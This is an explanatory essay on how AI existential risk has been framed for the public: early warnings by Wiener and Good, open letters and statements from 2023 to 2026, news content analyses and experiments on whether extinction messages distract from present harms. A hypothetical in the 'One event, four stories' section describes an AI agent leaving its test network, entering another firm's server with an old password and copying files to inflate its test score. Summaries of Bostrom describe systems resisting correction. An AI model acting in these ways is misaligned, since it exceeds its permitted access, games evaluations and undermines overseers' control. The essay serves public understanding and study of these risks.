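# AI risk as a question about humanity's survival, and whether public concern has outrun technical understanding

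## How AI risk came to be described as a question about humanity's survival

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers a future in which people live on but can never again decide their own future, but not a terrible war from which civilisation recovers. Most accounts of the danger involve superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, though several of the largest AI companies say they aim to.

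For decades, only a few mathematicians, philosophers and novelists discussed the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Since 2014, and especially since 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have presented it to the general public in newspaper articles, open letters and statements of a sentence or two. Readers have often encountered it as the single question of whether humanity will survive AI. A common reply is that public concern has outrun technical understanding. That reply contains at least three claims, which are easier to separate after looking at the texts that presented AI risk this way.

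### What a frame does

People can describe AI as a matter of jobs, fraud, surveillance or who owns the computers. Communication researchers call the choice among such descriptions framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. He wrote that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news about other countries. Journalists using it presented civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression and favoured American support for the other side.

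Many frames do only part of this, and Entman thought that what they omit could matter as much as what they include. He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between a certain result and a gamble. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as 200 people being saved, but by 22 percent when it was described as 400 people dying. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that readers have adopted it, which applies to all news coverage of AI.

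### Machines beyond control, 1951 to 1965

Worry about thinking machines is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might come to think better than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing expected that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The passage describes a danger to humanity's standing, not its survival.

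Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), came closer to the present argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

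Wiener then argued that a machine can work so fast that it finishes a task before anyone understands how it is doing it. The people in charge may have an off switch but not know that they need to use it, and if the goal they set differs slightly from what they wanted, they find out too late. His mild example was a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner discovers after six months that he has gone bankrupt making bottles nobody will buy. His grave example was a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore wanted people to make certain that the goal they gave a machine was "the purpose which we really desire".

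Wiener's concerns did not depend on machines becoming smarter than people. He expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. In *Science*, he raised a question about purposes and pace, and he offered little remedy beyond imagination and a refusal to assume that faster is better.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing on wartime code-breaking, introduced both superior machines and the word "survival" to the discussion, although he used the word to argue for building such machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better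 machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The current term for the mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs, with less and less human work.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a collection at organism.earth, ends the sentence there. The longer version, in a book excerpt on the reading service Bookmate, adds the condition "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Good left open what would happen if the machine were not docile, and later writers made that question their whole subject.

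### 2014: the question reaches the newspapers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with Wiener's concern about machines given the wrong purpose. He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly surpass human ability, that great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, and that a system with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from correcting it. He asked how to solve the problem of control before such a machine exists, since people might get only one attempt. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. Because nobody had built such a machine, Bostrom had little evidence from working systems and had to reason about intelligent agents in general.

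In 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an article for *The Independent*, prompted by a film starring Johnny Depp. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they warned first of autonomous weapons, then of economic upheaval, and in the more distant future of machines that might redesign themselves, outwit financial markets and invent weapons people could not understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

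They compared humanity's position to hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, and replying that it should call when it got here. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, but gave no probability or date for the latter. They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the matter.

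One of those four was the Future of Life Institute, founded that year with Tegmark as its president. It later organised the best-known open letters on the subject. Russell and Tegmark signed the 2023 letter, and Wilczek signed the 2025 statement. A rather small group of people has used this framing in one text after another, though the later lists of signatures run into the tens of thousands.

### Four questions, then one sentence

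In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The core of the letter is four questions, each beginning "Should we".

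The first question is whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, a harm that readers in 2023 could already picture. The second is whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The third is about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last is whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". (Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.) The four questions are phrased alike, and nothing marks where the list moves from things people had seen to things nobody had. The sourcing does not separate them either. A single footnote supports the claim of "profound risks to society and humanity" with twelve works, including both Bostrom's book and a paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language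 models.

The letter's questions are also all about what we should allow. A reader can answer "should we risk losing control of our civilisation?" without any view on how likely that is, and hardly anybody will answer yes. The letter then addresses who should decide, and opposes leaving the decision to "unelected tech leaders".

The letter is an unusually complete frame by Entman's functions. The problem is powerful systems that nobody can reliably control, the cause is an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and the judgement is that unelected executives have no right to settle the matter. The remedies are a pause, new regulators, audits, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic material, and public money for safety research. The letter contains no account of how control would be lost, and the word "extinction" does not appear in its body.

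By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The most prominent signatories were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The list is imperfect evidence of what these people believed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. The institute conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter, and that pranksters had added false names after the draft leaked. Within nine days of the letter's publication, the institute was also responding to criticism that warnings of this kind ignore present harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

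Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority, like efforts against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

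The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. In a brief preamble, the organisers explain that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. They were franker in the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), where they said they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that a person can hold in public without seeming extreme.

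The May sentence about extinction keeps the problem from the pause letter's frame but drops almost everything else. It gives no mechanism, date or probability, and "mitigating" could mean nearly anything. It also attributes the danger simply to "AI", whereas the March letter had attributed it to laboratories racing one another. That change may help to explain who signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the May sentence, but none of them appears among the prominent signatories that the institute listed for the pause letter.

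Reporters noticed how odd it was for company heads to warn against their own product. The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that experts had come together "again" to express worry about a technology that might end human life, and the article's web address contains the words "is it a marketing ploy".

### From warnings to demands

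In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title presents human extinction as a certain result of building superintelligence. Their thesis is narrower. It concerns a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and on roughly the present understanding of AI, as their colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A reader who sees only the title takes it as a prediction about every possible superintelligence and misses that better knowledge might change the outcome.

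Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify stopping, so their case does not depend on certainty. They distinguish the permanent loss of power to machines from catastrophes that humanity would probably survive, such as wars, mass unemployment or engineered pathogens. Their remedy is much more specific than the vague statement of May 2023. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and keep any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in inspected buildings. They concede that the political will for this does not exist.

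On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Extinction now appeared in a context paragraph, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with economic obsolescence and includes loss of freedom and dignity and risks to national security. AFP, in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, including such non-scientists as Prince Harry, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The statement's own site has since shown 71,390 signatures, while the institute's page of open letters gives 134,015, possibly because the two counts date from different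 times.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) both left the proposal's conditions out of their headlines, although the text below Bloomberg Law's headline mentioned the requirement of scientific consensus. Russell had objected to calling the proposal a ban in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now dates to March 2026. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

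The organisers also did not settle what they wanted to prohibit. The statement's context paragraph describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the phrase in Hardin's release is "most cognitive tasks" and Scher and colleagues write "all". Two people who both oppose superintelligence may therefore have different systems in mind, and developers might meet the "most" definition much sooner than the other two.

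By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, though Meta had been absent in 2023. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, the mechanism Good had described, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

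The signatories made a modest request. They asked for a slowdown to be made possible, not for anyone to slow down, and they did not specify what should trigger one. The statement does not mention extinction, but some of the personal comments underneath it do raise survival. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Readers could fairly take what employees signed to be about a governance problem if they saw only the joint text, or about the end of the world if they saw only Gao's comment.

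### Three claims inside one

The organisers of these texts wanted to decide what people discussed. Communication researchers call success at this agenda-setting, meaning the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. The founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues in the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared their answers with the news they were getting. It quotes the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". A match between the news and voters' answers does not by itself show which influenced the other, because editors also follow their readers.

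The first claim implied by "concern has outrun understanding" is therefore that news coverage determines which questions people ask about AI. For this to be true, the news would have to cover survival prominently, and people would have to raise it unprompted. If they mention jobs or fraud instead, the open letters made headlines but did not make survival one of the public's main concerns about AI.

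A separate claim is that the public is more alarmed than the experts. Testing it requires asking both groups the same question. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but a figure for the public alone cannot show whether the public is more alarmed than experts.

Some people attribute alarm about AI to ignorance. Researchers call this the knowledge-deficit model, and it implies that people who understand a technology better should fear it less. Open letters expressing concern seem to count against it, since the signatories include Hinton, Bengio and over a thousand employees of AI companies. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because signatories select themselves and the letters don't show which of their colleagues read the text and declined to sign.

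One of these claims can be true when another is false. Newspapers might get people thinking about extinction without making them more worried than researchers are, and a well-informed public could also be frightened.

"Understanding" can refer to what the public knows about AI or to what researchers know about the systems they build. The pause letter used the second sense when it described digital minds that "no one – not even their creators" can understand, predict or reliably control. Scher and colleagues explain that engineers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more. Researchers can sometimes find features in those weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice. In this sense, the claim that concern has outrun understanding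 is close to what the people who signed the letters were complaining about, rather than a rebuke to them. Their complaint does not establish the danger, since a system can be opaque to its makers and still be harmless.

Wiener had already described gaps in both designers' and the public's understanding of machines in 1960. He wrote that programming machines to learn leaves their designers without an effective understanding of how the machines reach their conclusions. He also thought the public's attitude rested on "an imperfect understanding" of modern machines, but that this made people complacent rather than alarmed. People who thought a machine could do only what somebody had put into it saw nothing to fear.

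## What news coverage of AI contains, measured by content analysis

If journalists had made survival a main question about AI, it should take up a good share of their coverage, but critics disagree on whether it does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says many technologists at private companies complain in conversation about relentlessly negative reporting obsessed with "killer robots", though the article's title points to the opposite fault. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nick Diakopoulos, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, spoke of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI".

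Newspapers print so much about AI that anyone can find articles to support either complaint. Instead of picking examples, researchers doing content analysis define a set of texts, code them all by the same rules, by hand or with software, and count the results. Diakopoulos himself later worked on one of these studies, in which extinction was a small part of the coverage.

### How the counting works

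Researchers first choose which outlets, dates and search terms to include. They then write a codebook, which lists and defines the categories, and two or more coders apply it separately to the same texts. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the coders agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders often disagree, the categories are probably too vague to produce reliable counts.

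People can code a few hundred articles by hand. For larger collections, some researchers use a topic model, software that groups words that appear in similar contexts, and then name each group. This can reveal themes nobody thought to look for, though naming the groups takes judgement. Others give a language model the codebook and compare its coding of a sample with that of human coders. They measure precision (the share of texts the model put in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of texts belonging in a category that the model put there). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

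Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model in their content analysis, but their percentages also depend on many decisions about procedure. They searched an online news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 containing any of 41 AI keywords, and found 1.2 million links. Keeping only national news outlets with a usable rating of political leaning left 163,314. They could download only 42,853 of those articles because the rest were behind paywalls or missing. The final collection covers 168 outlets in 27 countries, but it leans towards news that is free to read and excludes other languages.

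OpenAI's GPT-4o then identified 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and summarised 47,731 harms in them, about three per article. The researchers started their codebook from a published classification of AI risks drawn from 8 government and 16 company policies. The classification had no category for existential risk, so they added one. Two researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.97). Measured against their coding, GPT-4o's average F1 was only 0.60. Many of its mismatches were defensible alternatives, and the researchers judged about 15 percent of its choices plainly wrong. They reported results only for the six categories in which recall reached 0.7, including existential risk.

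### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

Existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles that described harm, or roughly 1,180 of them. Societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9 percent. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 articles about AI.

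Even that figure is too high for extinction alone, because the category also includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, and AI systems that act against human interests. An article counts if it mentions any of these even once. Existential risk still got nearly four times as much attention as AI's environmental harms (1.86 percent). Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent). Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional shares, at about 9 percent, and Africa had the lowest.

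In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), looked more closely at the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a different classification, and GPT-4o did far better with it (F1 of 0.90). Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 25.1 percent of harm-reporting articles in Israel, the lowest share, and 44.6 percent in South Africa, the highest. For malicious use of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, the share ranged from 31.1 percent in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia.

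In the United States, the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" reached 20 percent, but it combined left-leaning outlets' stories on subjects such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails with right-leaning outlets' stories about the annihilation of humankind. The figure therefore can't be used to measure coverage of extinction. The six-country study also gives little independent support to the 27-country one, because the researchers drew both samples from the same database over the same months.

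Worry about losing control of AI appeared in newspapers long before 2023. Fast and Horvitz (2017) tracked keywords and tone in thirty years of the New York Times. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, summarise the result as growing concern about loss of control, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. The concern could still have been rare even as it grew. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), who studied American newspapers, were among the few early researchers to deal explicitly with risks. Allaham and colleagues cite both studies as finding that AI coverage rose sharply.

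Newspaper articles rarely presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence just before ChatGPT. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. More than half mentioned technical shortcomings, and about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only a few raised a threat to humanity's existence, and mass job losses were nearly as rare, appearing in five articles. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic. Although the study was published in 2026, the articles it covers predate the open letters.

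Anthis and colleagues analysed a much larger sample, with 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Newspapers generally gave relatively more space to components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, and Twitter to social issues. The researchers' topic model also found a Twitter cluster that they labelled "existential risk", centred on words such as "destroy" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper cluster in their published selection mixed "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop". Talk of extinction may therefore have formed a more distinct subject on Twitter than in newspapers, but the list of clusters doesn't measure how much people wrote about each.

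They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023. In the interviews and texts, they identified three recurring debates: whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Human survival is relevant to the third debate, but someone can favour slowing down to protect jobs or elections without ever thinking about extinction.

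Most of these collections end in October 2024 or earlier, so they miss the call to prohibit superintelligence and everything that followed it. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) is more recent and evaluated 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 major outlets in 45 markets. Of the 16 storylines it tracked, the four leading ones were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between countries. "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control" ranked lower. AI beyond human oversight was the leading risk in coverage in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026.

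Her evidence is weaker than that of the academic studies. She works for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for public relations departments, and her report gives no figure for agreement between coders. The collection also ends in June, before alarm grew that autumn. Still, her findings fit the earlier results. In every period anyone has measured, extinction has been a minor subject in AI news, covered far less than ordinary economic and political harms.

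The open letters may still have reached people. A small share of an enormous volume of coverage is a lot of articles, and a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph in the business section.

### Whom reporters quote

Vicsek and colleagues analyzed 208 articles. People from companies appeared in 155 of them, experts without company ties in 134, politicians and officials in 35, and activists in 8. In 52 articles, every person quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. The researchers counted academics describing their own systems as having a stake. About 71 percent of those 52 articles focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12 percent of the articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

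The link between industry sources and favourable articles probably comes partly from the kind of story, since a reporter writing about a new product will call the people who made it, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will call somebody else. Reporters also didn't always go along with their sources. Costs still dominated in 21 percent of the articles that quoted only interested parties, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. The figure was 38 percent at the New York Times and 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal.

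Company executives still supplied much of the commentary in 2026. In a chart in Sanchis's report, chief executives account for 30 percent of it and other senior executives for 25 percent, compared with 14 percent for academics and 1 percent for trade unions. (Her summary puts chief executives at almost half, which does not match the chart.) Among AI company leaders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman together accounted for 58 percent of the coverage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accounted for 17 percent, up from 4 percent in 2025, when his firm's rivals easily exceeded that share, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*.

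A press that relies on company heads in this way will pass on their warnings along with their sales talk, and it may leave out people who doubt both. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and Sanchis lists Amodei's warnings of catastrophic risk among the things that got him coverage.

### Machines that know and want

Some critics suspect that journalists stir up fear by writing about AI as if it had a mind. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examines how common such language is, using 18,032 English-language articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. According to a published summary, the researchers isolated 1,631 articles mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They then hand-coded the 2,188 sentences in these articles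 that had a language model as the grammatical subject.

The researchers distinguished language that presents a system as an agent, such as "ChatGPT wrote the essay", from language that also gives it thoughts, such as "ChatGPT knows what you want". Of the articles about language models, 45.5 percent presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 percent (0.8 percent of the whole collection) credited it with something like human thinking. The researchers found no language that attributed feelings to the systems. Use of mental language varied between outlets but not between regions, which suggests it has more to do with house style than national culture.

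Only about 6 percent of the coded sentences denied that the system was an agent. The researchers objected to treating all language that implies agency as hype, since some writers use it as shorthand and others use it to attack the product, as when they call chatbots "bullshitters".

Mental language is a poor guide to how much a reporter has written about existential risk. Wiener's argument about badly chosen goals applies to any machine that works quickly and effectively towards the wrong end, whether or not it has a mind. An article could explain the argument without mental verbs such as "thinks", and an article that uses them may not discuss existential risk at all.

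### Whether the coverage is sensational

The best evidence that AI coverage is sensationalised comes from headlines. Freethink cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023 which found that headlines were often sensationalised and tended to carry warnings. Vicsek and colleagues point out that most researchers studying coverage after ChatGPT's release have looked only at headlines or parts of the text, because there were so many articles. Editors write headlines to attract readers, so relying on them will tend to make the coverage look more dramatic than it is.

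Researchers who read whole articles have found calmer coverage. Most of the 208 articles in the study by Vicsek and colleagues contained neither grand promises nor expressions of disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. The grand promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. In 2026, Sanchis judged coverage of risks to be "generally moderate rather than alarmist", with Europe's the most severe. She classed 47 percent of coverage as positive, down from 57 percent the year before, and 28 percent as negative, up from 13 percent. The tone has clearly worsened, but complaints about regulation, layoffs and cybercrime can account for much of that change, even without warnings about human extinction.

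João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found no systematic hype, but a recurring assumption that AI's effects are unavoidable even though nobody knows what they will be. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argued that presenting AI as inevitable has served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

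Some headlines about AI are sensational, but the coverage as a whole is not. Content analysis measures this imperfectly, because a lurid article about extinction and a careful one get the same code. Still, if lurid articles about extinction dominated the news, extinction would appear in far more than 7 percent of the articles about harm.

### One event, four stories

Articles in the same risk category can also lead readers to ask different questions. Imagine that an AI company is testing an agent, a program that carries out a long task with little supervision. The company intends to confine it to a closed network, but the agent finds an open connection, uses an old password to enter another firm's server, and copies files that raise its score on the test. The company discovers this the next day but waits three weeks before telling the other firm. A newspaper could report these events in at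 least four ways.

| Written up as | What the reporter puts first | What a reader is likely to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A safety failure | The agent broke the limits of its test | Can engineers make such systems stay within limits? |
| A security breach | An old password still opened the server | Is my data safe with these firms? |
| A corporate scandal | Executives kept quiet for three weeks | Who knew, and who should answer for it? |
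| A sign of extinction | People lost control of a machine | Could we stop a more capable one? |

All four articles could be accurate in every detail, but they suggest different remedies: better testing, a changed password, a fine, or a halt to AI development. The security version could be written with almost no mention of AI. The extinction version assumes that a much more capable system would do the same kind of thing and that nobody could shut it down, which the events themselves don't establish. Whether an article includes that assumption can depend on whether the reporter calls a researcher or the company's lawyer.

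A case from September 2026 shows how the corporate story about AI can displace the one about extinction. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Many people treated Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or a deliberate attempt to market through fear. Both readings raise questions about Anthropic's motives, and people can accept either one without asking whether Hubinger's estimate is reasonable.

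A content analysis could count all these versions, but Entman's caution about frames still applies, because counting texts doesn't show what readers take from them. That requires experiments on readers, and there are signs that coverage and opinion can move in opposite directions. Sanchis found that expressions of trust fell from 35 percent of the emotional signals in AI coverage in 2025 to 26 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the share of people in her firm's surveys who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28 to 33 percent. She suspects that people relied increasingly on their own experience of using it.

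## Experiments on what extinction messages do to people's concerns

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, a Nature editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* argued against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about present harms, which researchers can test.

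### Who makes the charge, and how distraction is supposed to work

Critics who otherwise have little in common argue that talk of extinction distracts from current problems. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called it a diversion by the same people who put money into AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said it takes the focus away from what matters now. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also argued that current problems deserve full attention, even though others were using that argument against large AI companies like his. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Even before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had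 said that stories about superintelligence might draw attention from pressing issues.

Critics describe at least two ways that extinction messages could distract from AI's present harms. One depends on readers having limited attention, so that someone who starts worrying about extinction worries less about a biased hiring program. The other depends on how companies and governments act. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects several versions of this second argument, in which extinction talk makes a company's products seem powerful, attracts investment, and gives executives a large say in regulation. The executives can then call for rules on future machines while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance today. This second kind of distraction could happen even if no reader's concerns changed.

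### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

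In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how dramatic they sounded.

Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

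The extinction headlines did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31, but this result did not hold up after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. (The researchers had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, some will look confirmed by chance.)

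If extinction headlines distract readers from present harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower than people who read no headlines. The table gives the difference in ratings. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
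| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This fall matters because it is the largest change in the table and critics had predicted it. The third study did not replicate it. That study's p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight fall but not with one of 0.42.

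Unlike the second study, the third had no British participants, and each participant rated all the statements about present harms instead of one chosen at random. Either difference might explain the discrepancy, and so might chance.

People also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even if they had just read about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". This fairly describes their answers about likelihood, but they gave the two kinds of risk about the same score for impact. It seems odd to rate human extinction as no more significant than biased software. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too short, because someone who gives job losses a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

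Another weakness of ratings as a test of distraction is that people can rate everything as more worrying without deciding what to neglect. Rankings force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies, but their main results are about ratings.

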